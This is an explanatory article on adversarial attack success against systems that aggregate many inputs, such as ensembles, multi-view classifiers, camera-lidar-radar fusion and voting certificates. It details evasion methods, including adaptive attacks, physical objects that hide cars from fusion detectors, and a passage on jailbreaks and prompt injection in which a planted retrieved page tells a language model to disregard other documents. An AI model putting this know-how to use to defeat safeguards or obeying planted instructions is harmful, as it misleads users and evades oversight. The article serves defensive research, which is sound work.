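# Adversarial attack success against systems that decide from one input and systems that decide from many

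## What does it mean to decide from one input or from many?

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input of a machine-learning system so that the system decides wrongly. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have built such attacks against image classifiers, speech recognition, malware detectors and the safeguards around language models. The idea is older than today's neural networks, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists 2004 work on fooling spam filters among the early cases.

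Some of these systems decide from one input, such as a classifier that labels a single photograph, and the attacker has only that classifier to fool. Others combine several things before deciding, such as pictures from several cameras, hundreds of patches cut from one microscope slide, or the votes of several models. Combining often makes an attack harder, but it can also have no effect or make the attack easier. The outcome depends on how many of the combined parts the attacker can influence, how much their errors coincide, and what rule turns them into one decision.

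### The panda

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added noise to a photograph of a panda, so faint that the altered version looks the same to a person. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (The percentages are in the caption of a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the two photographs.)

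The noise is far from random. For every number in the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moves it a fixed distance ε in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights, J the error that training reduces, and η the resulting perturbation. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change in pixel value that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

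Goodfellow and his co-authors explained, mostly with arithmetic, how such small changes to an input can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is m. Moving every input by ε in the direction that hurts the classifier shifts the total by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so changing each by 0.007 can shift the total by roughly 1,000 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their attacks on deep networks succeeded.

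Even a single input consists of many smaller inputs, and the attacker controls all of them. A larger number of inputs therefore doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

### What the attacker may do, and how to count success

An attack is only interesting if it is limited, since anyone can change a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" by swapping the photograph. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask anyone proposing a defence to state a budget, which consists of a measure of distance between the original and altered inputs and a maximum distance ε. For images the common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one number. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ₂ norm measures the Euclidean size of the whole change, and the ℓ₀ norm counts how many values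 changed. Each number has its own limit under ℓ∞, while under ℓ₂ and ℓ₀ the attacker divides a total among the numbers. A small change isn't always the right limit, since altered malware can differ from the original by any amount as long as it still works as malware. A budget may also limit how many inputs the attacker can change or how many tries the attacker gets.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the size of the perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so this restriction is less of a handicap than it sounds. An attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target too.

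An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes it as an attack that is built after the defender has fully specified the defence, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the stated budget and access. White-box access doesn't guarantee that an attack is adaptive, because an attacker can have all of a model's weights and still run a standard attack that happens to fail against the defence.

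Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the system still decides correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the system gives the wrong decision that the attacker wanted. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because their denominators can differ. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that labelled about 64% of images correctly without an attack and 48% under a standard one. They reported an attack success rate of 52%, which counts every wrong answer, but the classifier got about 36% of the images wrong even without an attack. Of the images it originally got right, it got only about a quarter wrong under attack.

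Both numbers depend on which attacks were tried. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a given decision.

### Four meanings of "many"

People say that a system "uses many inputs" or "votes" when they mean quite different arrangements.

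The simplest case of deciding from many inputs is a system that receives several genuine ones. *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (Sun and Sun, 2020) attacks a classifier that recognises a three-dimensional shape from pictures, or views, taken at several angles. The classifier extracts features from each view separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across the views. The defender chooses how many views to take. The first fact to establish is whether the attacker can alter one, some or all of them. Sun and Sun limit the change to each pixel, so an attacker who can alter every view can use the full limit in each one. If the limit applied to the total change across all views, the same attacker would have less to use in each view as more were added. NIST similarly distinguishes video attacks that alter a few frames from those that alter all of them.

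Multiple-instance learning also works from genuine inputs, but structures them more loosely. The system receives a bag of inputs, called instances, such as all the patches cut from one slide. The training labels ("tumour" or "no tumour") apply only to the whole bag. An attacker might alter one instance or all of them, and the budget can again apply to each instance or to the sum.

Deciding from many copies of one input is different from deciding from many inputs. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense of this kind called randomized smoothing. The defender might make a hundred copies of a single photograph, add different random noise to each, classify them all and take the most common answer. The attacker perturbs the original once, within a single perturbation budget, and all hundred copies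 carry that same perturbation. The defender controls only the noise, so drawing it independently for each copy does not make the classifier's errors independent.

In an ensemble, several models judge one input. The members might be image classifiers trained in different ways, or a stack of safeguards around a chatbot. The defender picks the members and the rule for combining their outputs. The attacker again has one input and one budget, but must find a change that works on enough members at once. How hard that is depends on transfer, which is how often a change that works on one member also works on the others.

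An attacker can also make many attempts, submitting inputs until one succeeds. The size limit applies to each attempt, and the total that matters is how many attempts the defender allows. Lucas and colleagues show how easily repeated attempts are confused with voting over copies. A smoothed classifier makes each decision by taking a vote over a hundred noisy copies of the input, which steadies the answer. But if it draws fresh noise for each submission, an attacker can submit the same image again and may succeed on a different draw. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in, and the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

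Deployed systems mix these approaches freely. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector in which several models examine different aspects of a web page's image and pass uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images and had not used mathematical methods. Such an ensemble doesn't stop a phisher from trying another page.

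### Eleven judges

An aggregation rule combines several judgments into one. Each judge can be a model, a view of the input, or a noisy copy of the input passed through a classifier. If eleven judges examine an attacked input and the attack fools each of them with probability 0.3, the chance that it fools the whole system depends heavily on the aggregation rule.

Under majority voting the attacker needs six. If the judges' errors are independent, meaning that fooling one leaves the odds for the others unchanged, the chance is

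Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.078

where C(11, k) counts the ways to pick k judges from eleven. The attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, against 30% for a single judge. If the judges always err together, the vote is theatre and the figure stays at 30%. Suppose instead that any judge may object and block the input. Now the attacker must fool all eleven, and with independent errors the chance is 0.3¹¹, about 2 in a million.

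| The attacker must fool | Independent errors, 0.3 each | Identical errors, 0.3 each | Independent errors, 0.6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one judge | 98% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| a majority (six) | 7.8% | 30% | 75% |
| all eleven | 0.0002% | 30% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the attack is stronger and fools each judge with probability 0.6. The majority now fails about 75% of the time, so the defender would do better to rely on just one of the eleven judges. Majority voting reduces errors when each judge is fooled less than half the time and increases them when each is fooled more than half the time.

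The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this result to Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed majority votes on yes-or-no questions under two premises, competence and independence. An attacker targets both, but designers tend to forget competence. Each member of a panel may be right 95% of the time on ordinary inputs but only 40% of the time on attacked ones, in which case majority voting improves the ordinary results and makes the attacked results worse.

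The independence assumption is doubtful even without an attacker. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" among human voters, and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds beat small groups but remain fallible. But Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues show in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* that dependent classifiers can improve dramatically on a single one. For example, if each of the eleven judges fails 30% of the time, but the errors are spread so evenly that the attack always fools three or four judges, the majority is never fooled.

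An attack can also succeed against the group more often than its 30% average against each judge. If it fools exactly six judges in 55% of cases and none in the other 45%, it still averages 30% per judge but wins 55% of the time. A careful attacker would aim for roughly this pattern, since effort spent on fooling a seventh judge is wasted.

The rule that looks best in the table, which requires an attacker to fool all eleven judges, depends most on the judges erring independently. Suppose that in 1% of attacks the judges are either all fooled or all correct, and that in the other 99% they err independently. The attacker's success rate against majority voting barely changes, from 7.8% to 8.0%, but the chance of fooling all eleven rises from 2 in a million to 3 in a thousand, about 1,700 times higher. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of several safeguards assumes that such shared failures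 never happen, which is why measured correlations between real safeguards matter so much.

Letting any one judge block an input also means blocking more harmless inputs from honest users. If each judge wrongly objects to 1% of harmless inputs, independently, the panel blocks 10.5% of them. At 5% each, it blocks 43%, whereas a majority rule with the same judges would block about 6 in a million. The defender can make each judge less likely to object, but keeping the panel's false alarms to 1% requires each judge to object to only about 0.09% of harmless inputs. Such judges are easier to fool, so the 0.3 chance of fooling each one would rise. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone whose defence rejects inputs to report how the rejections affect performance on clean data, across the whole range of thresholds.

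Rules that combine scores instead of votes have their own weaknesses. Suppose a positive score favours the correct label, ten judges give +1, and the attack drives the eleventh to −12. The average is negative, so the decision is wrong, even though the vote was ten to one for the correct label. If the system takes the maximum instead, the difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's goal. When an alarm is raised whenever the highest of eleven danger scores crosses a threshold, an attacker who wants to hide something must keep all eleven below it, while one who wants to cause a false alarm needs to push only one above it.

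### Why the attack has to know the rule

All of this assumes the 0.3, but in practice that figure comes from a test. Both the figure and the pattern of errors depend on the attack as much as on the judges. Judges whose mistakes look independent under a standard attack may fail together once an attacker searches for a perturbation that fools them all.

The system that Zhang and colleagues examined is a good example of deciding from many inputs. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several internal layers of the network, and merges the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest for each class. Under AutoAttack, a well-regarded suite of standard attacks, the system had 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) at a budget of 8/255.

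Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original evaluation's attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have a wrongly classified neighbour within reach, then ran the attack. It passed this test only 60% of the time because of gradient masking. The randomness and the combining rule had made the error surface so jagged that the attack could not reliably find the adversarial examples by following the slope, even though they still existed.

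Their main trick was to ignore the rule. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built perturbations against that smoother system, and moved them across to the real one. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the slope over many draws of the noise brought it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different error function to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same sequence took it from 47.9% to 13.8%. (Attacks need checking too. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times over the limit, and Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it.)

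Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles. One ensemble took a majority vote among three models that store their numbers at different precision. The attackers targeted the average of the three models' probabilities and reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They note that the average was technically the wrong target, since fooling two of the three models is enough to win the vote. Another ensemble, trained to make its members disagree, had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01, but its designers had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy to 10% by using 250 larger steps, then to zero by repeating the attack and adding a second kind.

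Carlini and colleagues conclude that non-adaptive evaluation is "of very limited utility". A stock attack may be a fair model of the average attacker today, since real attackers often put in little effort, as the phishing pages show. But it stops being a fair model once attackers try harder. Testing with a stock attack also doesn't show whether the combination made wrong decisions rarer or only harder for one particular tool to find, which is what a defender of a combined system needs to know.

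Researchers working on language models have had to relearn this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Most of the twelve had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive search more than 95%. For this reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which treats a stack of such safeguards as an ensemble, bases its figures on attacks by an adversary who knows the defence. It flags the one safeguard that its budget was too small to attack that way.

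## What happens when the attacker can change only some of the inputs?

Suppose a classifier identifies an object from twelve pictures, each taken from a different side, and an attacker can alter one of them. Sun and Sun ran the most direct early test of whether the other eleven are enough for it to classify the object correctly, using the shape classifier from the previous section.

### Twelve views of a shape

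The shapes came from ModelNet40, a public set of 12,311 three-dimensional computer models in 40 categories. A virtual camera took twelve pictures of each shape, one every 30 degrees. To compare with the multi-view network, Sun and Sun trained twelve single-view networks, one per angle, and a thirteenth network on all twelve pictures joined into one large input. Without an attack, the thirteen networks each got about 92% of shapes right, and the multi-view network got 94.5% right.

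The attacker could shift every pixel of a view by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255). Sun and Sun measured the damage as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. They used three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version that takes up to 100 small steps, and a variant of the iterative version in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier ones. They built the perturbations either on the single-view networks, hoping they would transfer to the multi-view network, or directly on the multi-view network ("end to end").

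| Network and attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Single-view networks, attacked directly | 58 to 69 |
| Multi-view, one view altered, transferred | at most 0.4 |
| Multi-view, one view altered, end to end | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Multi-view, seven important views altered, end to end | about 20 |
| Multi-view, all twelve altered, transferred from the thirteenth network | about 8 |
| Multi-view, all twelve altered, transferred from the other twelve | 28 to 31 |
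| Multi-view, all twelve altered, end to end | about 62 |

Altering one view has almost no effect on accuracy. Much of this is probably due to how the network combines views, which is to keep the largest value of each feature. An attacker who controls one view can raise a feature's value but can't lower it while another view still supplies it. To erase the real features of a chair, the attacker has to alter nearly every picture of it. The middle of the table fits this explanation, since altering the first seven views lowers accuracy by about 20 points and altering the last five lowers it by another 40 or so.

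Sun and Sun conclude that multi-view models are more robust than single-view ones. Their results support this for an attacker who can reach only one or two views, but not for one who can reach every view. They compare the smallest single-view loss, 58 points, with a multi-view loss of 31, but the 58 comes from direct perturbations and the 31 from transferred ones. When both kinds of network face a direct one-step attack, the twelve single-view networks lose 62.8 points on average and the multi-view network loses 62.6. The thirteenth network, which receives all twelve pictures at once, has the largest loss, up to 69 points.

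All of these numbers are also a little suspect. The one-step attack on all views lowered the multi-view network's accuracy by 62.6 points, and the 100-step attack lowered it by 62.1. An attack that recomputes the gradient at each of 100 steps should do clearly better than a one-step attack, and when it doesn't, the usual suspicion is that it is getting stuck. Sun and Sun also report that no attack worked at a budget of 0.01, although Goodfellow and his co-authors got a network to classify a panda as a gibbon at 0.007. The 62-point drop is therefore best read as the least that a competent attacker could achieve, and the one-point drop from altering a single view might also grow under a better attack.

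### One bad view can be enough

Other systems suffered more damage. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one randomly chosen view of each object, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. Their targets were "trusted" multi-view classifiers, which estimate how certain each view is and give more weight to the more certain ones. On PIE, a face-image dataset, TMC's accuracy fell from 92% to 18% and that of the newer ECML from 94% to 42%, while TMNR's fell only from 90% to 74%. The damage was milder on another dataset, MSRC, where ECML fell from 92% to 80%. Results often vary by ten points or more between training runs, but the contrast with Sun and Sun's one point is far too large to be noise.

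The combining rule again looks like the main suspect. TMC merges its views with Dempster's rule, a formula from the theory of evidence. Each view spreads a total of 1 over the possible classes and an "uncertain" share u. For two views, the merged belief in class k is

bₖ = (bₖ¹bₖ² + bₖ¹u² + bₖ²u¹) / (1 − M)

where the raised numbers mark the view (they aren't powers) and M adds up the products of beliefs in different classes, a measure of conflict. Take an honest view that puts 0.6 on the right class and leaves 0.4 uncertain. The attacker makes the other view put 0.95 on a wrong class and leave 0.05 uncertain. The merged result puts 0.88 on the wrong class and 0.07 on the right one. A second honest view like the first doesn't rescue the decision, since the wrong class still gets 0.75.

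Weighting views by certainty makes sense when blurred or noisy views are also uncertain. An adversarial view is often wrong but very certain, so under this rule it determines the decision. In the example with one honest view, the merged uncertainty is about 0.05, far below that view's own 0.4. Wang and colleagues measured something similar on ECML, whose estimated uncertainty fell under attack while its accuracy collapsed.

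The paper's own defence tries to separate the clean part of each view from the adversarial part. It kept 89% accuracy on PIE, but on Scene, a harder dataset, accuracy fell from 74% to 49%. However, the test used ten steps of a standard attack, and the defence was trained on attacked views. The previous section gave several cases in which similar accuracy figures fell under an attack designed for the defence.

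### Cameras, lidar and radar

A self-driving car also decides from several views, but it has only two or three kinds of sensor. Cameras supply colour and texture. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Radar is coarser but works better in fog and darkness. Engineers combine ("fuse") the readings partly for accuracy and partly for safety, expecting that one sensor's readings will reveal errors in another's.

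*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models while corrupting one sensor at a time. Corrupting the camera hurt the models much more than corrupting the radar. The mildest setting of vertical motion blur cut the detection scores of two object detectors by 14% and 20%, and raised the average error of three depth estimators by roughly 50%, 100% and 250%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' scores by about 3% and raised the depth errors by 2 to 4%.

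It would be odd to call these models robust to radar attacks and leave it there. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors typically propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Corrupted radar points drop out, but so would correct radar points about a car that the camera missed. A system that barely uses its second sensor loses little when that sensor fails, and gains little from it when the first one fails. (The corruptions were blurs, lens distortions and the like, with no search for the worst case, so a determined attacker could presumably do more on either side.)

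A model can still be attacked through a sensor it relies on less. Models that fuse camera and lidar get most of their three-dimensional information from the lidar, but Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked five of them through the camera alone. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and optimised a patch that could be printed and stuck on an object. On average, the detection score of the targeted object fell from 0.727 to 0.151. Two of the models were sensitive to the whole scene, so a patch on the road or a wall could hide objects near it. On these two, average precision across objects fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

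Cheng and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy network that computes each fused feature as a weighted sum of all the image and lidar features. If the attacker shifts one image feature by Δ, each fused feature cᵢ shifts by wᵢΔ, where wᵢ is the weight connecting it to that image feature. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight therefore changes, even though the lidar data are untouched. After that layer, the system no longer has a separate, uncorrupted lidar signal to fall back on.

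Keeping the sensors' judgments separate until the end avoids this. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, studied a system in which camera, lidar and radar each run their own detector. A car counts as detected if any of the three finds it, so an attacker must fool all three to hide it. On 100 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, an older attack that affects only camera and lidar hid the car from the camera 99% of the time and from the lidar about half the time. Its success rate against the whole system was zero because the radar always found the car.

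Zhu and colleagues then built objects that affect all three sensors and hid the car in 94% of the scenes. A weaker version of the attack hid the car from lidar, camera and radar in 67%, 79% and 65% of scenes, but from all three at once in only 34%. Multiplying the three rates also gives 34%, so the sensors' misses behaved almost as if they were independent. For the full attack, the product and the measured rate are both 94%. That attack beat the combined system because it was very good against each sensor, and it didn't need a weakness that the sensors shared.

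The attack also worked on a road. Zhu and colleagues used two objects, with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre, to hide a parked sedan from a test vehicle in 90% of 351 recorded frames. The vehicle never detected the sedan from more than 15 metres away. It detected it in 24% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, a distance at which it may be too late to brake.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had already attacked two sensors with a single 3D-printed object. It evaded both more than 91% of the time in digital tests and 85 to 90% of the time in a miniature physical set-up. In a driving simulator, a car running the open-source Apollo system hit an adversarial traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. They also state the assumption behind fusion as a defence, that if at least one source is untouched, some fusion algorithm could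 always rely on it and get the answer right. That is true, but the algorithm would have to know which source is untouched.

The attacks so far hid something, but an attacker may instead want to make the car brake for nothing. If the system acts on any detection, the attacker needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring sensors to agree helps only if the attacker can't fake the agreement. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted false cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 KITTI scenes, so that both sensors placed the object at the same spot. The detector accepted 342 of them, or 85.5%. They edited recorded data and did not build the hardware, so the result assumes that an attacker could produce such signals on a road. To tell how much the agreement contributed to the 85.5%, one would need to compare it with the success rate when the same false objects appear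 in only one sensor's data.

An attacker can sometimes keep the sensors in agreement while tampering with only one. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a "frustum attack", which places false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image. The attack compromised camera–lidar systems as well as lidar-only ones. Delaying genuine data may also be enough. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), an attack named DejaVu cut 3D detection performance by 88.5% by delaying the lidar by a single frame, which made the fusion step match genuine readings from two different moments.

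There is still little research on attackers who can change only some of the inputs. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few target the fusion layer, even though that layer is supposed to provide the redundancy.

### Counting votes

All of the results above come from particular attacks. For some combining rules, though, a defender can get a certificate by simple counting.

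Let each of twelve inputs go to its own classifier, and let each classifier cast one vote. Nine vote "chair" and three vote "table". An attacker who changes one input can at most turn one "chair" vote into a "table" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After two changed inputs the count is 7 to 5 and the answer is still "chair". After three it is 6 to 6, and a cautious defender counts a tie as a loss. In general, if the leading class has A votes and the runner-up B, the decision survives any t changed inputs as long as

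A − B > 2t

This certificate holds whether the attacker adds slight noise to the changed inputs or replaces them outright. It doesn't require the classifiers to err independently, and the defender doesn't need to know which inputs the attacker chose. Even an attacker who knows every classifier fully can control at most t votes.

The certificate requires each vote to depend only on its own input. Sun and Sun's multi-view network and the fusion models that Cheng and colleagues attacked don't meet this condition, because they merge features before deciding. A vote among Sun and Sun's twelve single-view networks would meet it. If all twelve agreed, the decision would stay the same even if an attacker altered five of the views in any way. Sun and Sun didn't test such a vote, and it would probably be less accurate on unaltered inputs than a network that looks at all the views together.

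If one changed input can affect m votes instead of one, the condition becomes A − B > 2mt. An attacker who can only block inputs, such as by covering a lens, narrows the gap by one vote per input instead of two, so the 9 to 3 decision would survive five blocked inputs. A certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable, so a panel that votes 12 to 0 for the wrong answer can still be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the decision is both correct and certified by the vote count.

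By the same arithmetic, voting between two sensors doesn't protect a car when one of them is attacked. Two sensors in full agreement have a gap of 2, and surviving one attacked sensor requires a gap of more than 2. Comparing a camera with a lidar can reveal that they disagree, but voting can't determine which is right. Three sensors in agreement survive one attacked sensor. Against the objects that Zhu and colleagues built, m is 3, because a single object reaches every sensor.

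### Patches and planted documents

Voting can also work within a single image if the attacker can change only part of it. In the standard case, a printed patch, the attacker can change every pixel in one small square but none outside it. The defender cuts the image into blocks, uses a classifier to identify the object from each block separately, and takes a vote. The patch can affect only the votes from blocks it touches.

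If an image 224 pixels square is divided into blocks 32 pixels square, there are 49 blocks. An attacker who can place a patch 32 pixels square anywhere on the image can touch four blocks by covering a corner where they meet. The leading class then needs a margin of more than 8 votes. The table gives the same calculation for other block sizes, assuming only two classes receive votes.

| Side of a block, in pixels | Blocks | Most blocks a patch can touch | Votes needed for a certificate |
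|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 9 | 108 (55%) |
| 32 | 49 | 4 | 29 (59%) |
| 56 | 16 | 4 | 13 (81%) |

Small blocks have the best results in the last column, but a classifier that sees only a 16-pixel square of fur may not reliably distinguish a cat from a dog. Large blocks give each vote more information but require a larger winning margin. Designers of patch defences therefore have to compromise on block size. Some let the blocks overlap or use long strips, which changes how many regions a patch can touch but not the principle.

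The condition about separate inputs is easy to break by accident. In an ordinary deep network, the features at one position usually depend on a large part of the image, so a small patch can change the features almost everywhere, and a vote over them certifies nothing. The defender has to restrict each vote to a small part of the image, either by blanking out the rest or by using a network whose features each cover a small area. The certificate also fails if the attacker can change every pixel slightly, as with the panda, because the perturbation then affects all the blocks. Small changes to every input need a different theory, which the next section covers.

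Question-answering systems built on language models have a similar problem with documents. Such a system searches a collection or the web, then gives the model the question and the best matches, say ten documents. The model normally reads all ten together, so an attacker who plants one page can use it both to state a falsehood and to instruct the model to disregard the other nine.

The "isolate-then-aggregate" design prevents this by asking the question ten times, with one document each time, and then combining the answers. A planted page can spoil only the answer the model gives while reading it. Suppose four documents lead to the right answer and the model abstains on the other six because they don't mention the subject. The vote is 4 to 0. Replacing one of the four good documents with a planted page makes it 3 to 1, and replacing two makes it 2 to 2. The system can therefore certify its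 answer against one planted page but not two, even though it read ten documents, because the six abstentions add nothing to the margin.

Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same vote in different words. One remedy is to count keywords across the separate answers, keep those that appear in enough of them, and have the model write its final reply from those keywords alone. The planted page's instructions don't reach that last step unless enough other pages repeat them.

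Isolation requires ten calls to the model instead of one, and it fails on questions whose answers depend on combining two documents. If one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, the model can't tell from either page alone where the film's director was born.

The larger weakness is in the value of t. The defender chooses how many documents to retrieve but doesn't control how many the attacker plants, and somebody who can publish one misleading page can often publish six and write them to rank well. Copying causes the same problem with no extra effort by the attacker. If four retrieved pages took a fact from the same encyclopedia entry, one edit to that entry changes four votes. Counting documents therefore overstates the system's safety. The defender should count separate origins instead, which is much harder to do automatically.

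### When half the sensors are captured

With twelve unanimous voters, majority voting protects against five changed inputs, and with a hundred it protects against 49, always fewer than half. Engineers who study distributed detection have long known a more general form of this limit, which doesn't come from a flaw in majority voting.

In a standard engineering problem, many sensors each make a noisy observation and send a one-bit report to a fusion centre, which must decide between two possibilities, such as "aircraft" and "no aircraft". An attacker has captured a share α of the sensors and controls what they send, but the centre doesn't know which ones. Engineers call the captured sensors Byzantine, after a parable about generals, some of whom are traitors.

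Say an honest sensor reports correctly with probability p, which is above one half. A captured sensor makes the same observation and reports the opposite, so its report is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that a randomly chosen report is correct is then

(1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = p − α(2p − 1)

With p = 0.8, this chance is 0.8 when no sensors are captured and 0.56 when 40% are. Because 0.56 is still above 0.5, a large enough number of sensors can settle the question. But the margin above 0.5 has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.06, and the number of reports needed grows with the inverse square of that margin, so the centre needs roughly 25 times as many sensors for the same confidence. At α = ½ the chance is exactly 0.5 for every value of p. The reports then look the same whether or not there is an aircraft, so neither more sensors nor a cleverer rule can get an answer from them.

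The attacker may need less than half. If the captured sensors somehow know the truth, and don't have to rely on their own noisy observations, they can lie every time. Honest sensors still make honest mistakes, which help the liars. Setting the probability of an "aircraft" report equal in both cases gives a critical share of

α = (2p − 1) / 2p

For perfect honest sensors, this is again one half. It falls to 37.5% for sensors that are right 80% of the time, and to about 17% for sensors that are right 60% of the time. Many weak sensors are therefore a poorer defence than their number suggests if the attacker has more accurate information than they provide.

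The centre can do better when it can tell sensors apart, because it can learn over time to discount a minority that keeps contradicting the rest. This also stops working when half the sensors are captured, because each half contradicts the other equally often and the centre can't tell which half is honest. It then needs information from outside the group, such as one sensor under physical guard or a later check on whether an aircraft arrived.

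## If every input can be changed a little, does more data still help?

When an attacker can change every input slightly, counting votes can't certify a decision, so the defender has to hope that enough data will outweigh the small changes.

Suppose a defender receives n samples from one of two sources and must decide which source produced them. Both sources have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the first has mean 0 and the second has mean 1. The defender averages the samples and answers "second source" if the average is above a threshold. The attacker wants samples from the second source to pass for samples from the first, and may shift each one down by up to 0.5. With the full shift, the attacked samples have mean 0.5, so the sensible threshold is 0.25, midway between 0 and 0.5. With one sample, the defender is wrong about 40% of the time. With a hundred samples, the standard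 deviation of the average falls to 0.1, and the error rate falls to 0.6%.

| Allowed shift per sample | Error with 1 sample | Error with 100 samples | Samples needed for 0.6% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.00003% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.6% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 31% | 2,500 |
| 1 or more | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Averaging more samples reduces the noise but not the effect of the attack, because the attack shifts every sample in the same direction. A shift of s leaves a gap of 1 − s between the means, and the number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows with the inverse square of that gap. At s = 1, the attacked samples have the same distribution as samples from the first source, so no test can distinguish them.

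The table assumes that the defender knows the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each sample by 0.5, a defender who keeps the threshold at 0.5, which is right when nobody attacks, misses half of the attacked sequences of any length. If the attacker can shift each sample by 0.6, the attacked samples have a mean of 0.4, which is below the threshold, so more data makes the defender miss more attacks. The defender misses 54% with one sample and 84% with a hundred. With a hundred samples, a threshold of 0.2 would reduce the error to about 2%.

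Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that more data can also fail to help when an attacker corrupts a share of the samples, for example by capturing sensors. They construct two sources with only three possible values, and a test designed for slightly less corruption than actually occurs. As samples accumulate, the test's two error probabilities add up to 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. Designing for more corruption has a drawback too, because a tiny increase in the corrupted share can sharply raise the number of samples that even the best test needs.

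### The source identification game

*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) uses a two-player game to find the breaking point for sources that aren't Gaussian. Source X represents normal conditions and source Y an anomaly, such as an intruder's network traffic or a scanned picture passed off as a photograph. The defender sees a sequence of n samples and must decide whether it came from X. The attacker alters a sequence from Y to try to make the defender attribute it to X. The budget L limits the average change per sample.

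The defender must keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 2^(−λn), for some positive λ. Within that limit, the defender tries to miss as few attacks as possible, while the attacker tries to avoid detection. Barni and Tondi let the defender use only the sequence's histogram, meaning how often each value occurs. This discards the order, which carries no information in an unaltered sequence if the source's samples are independent.

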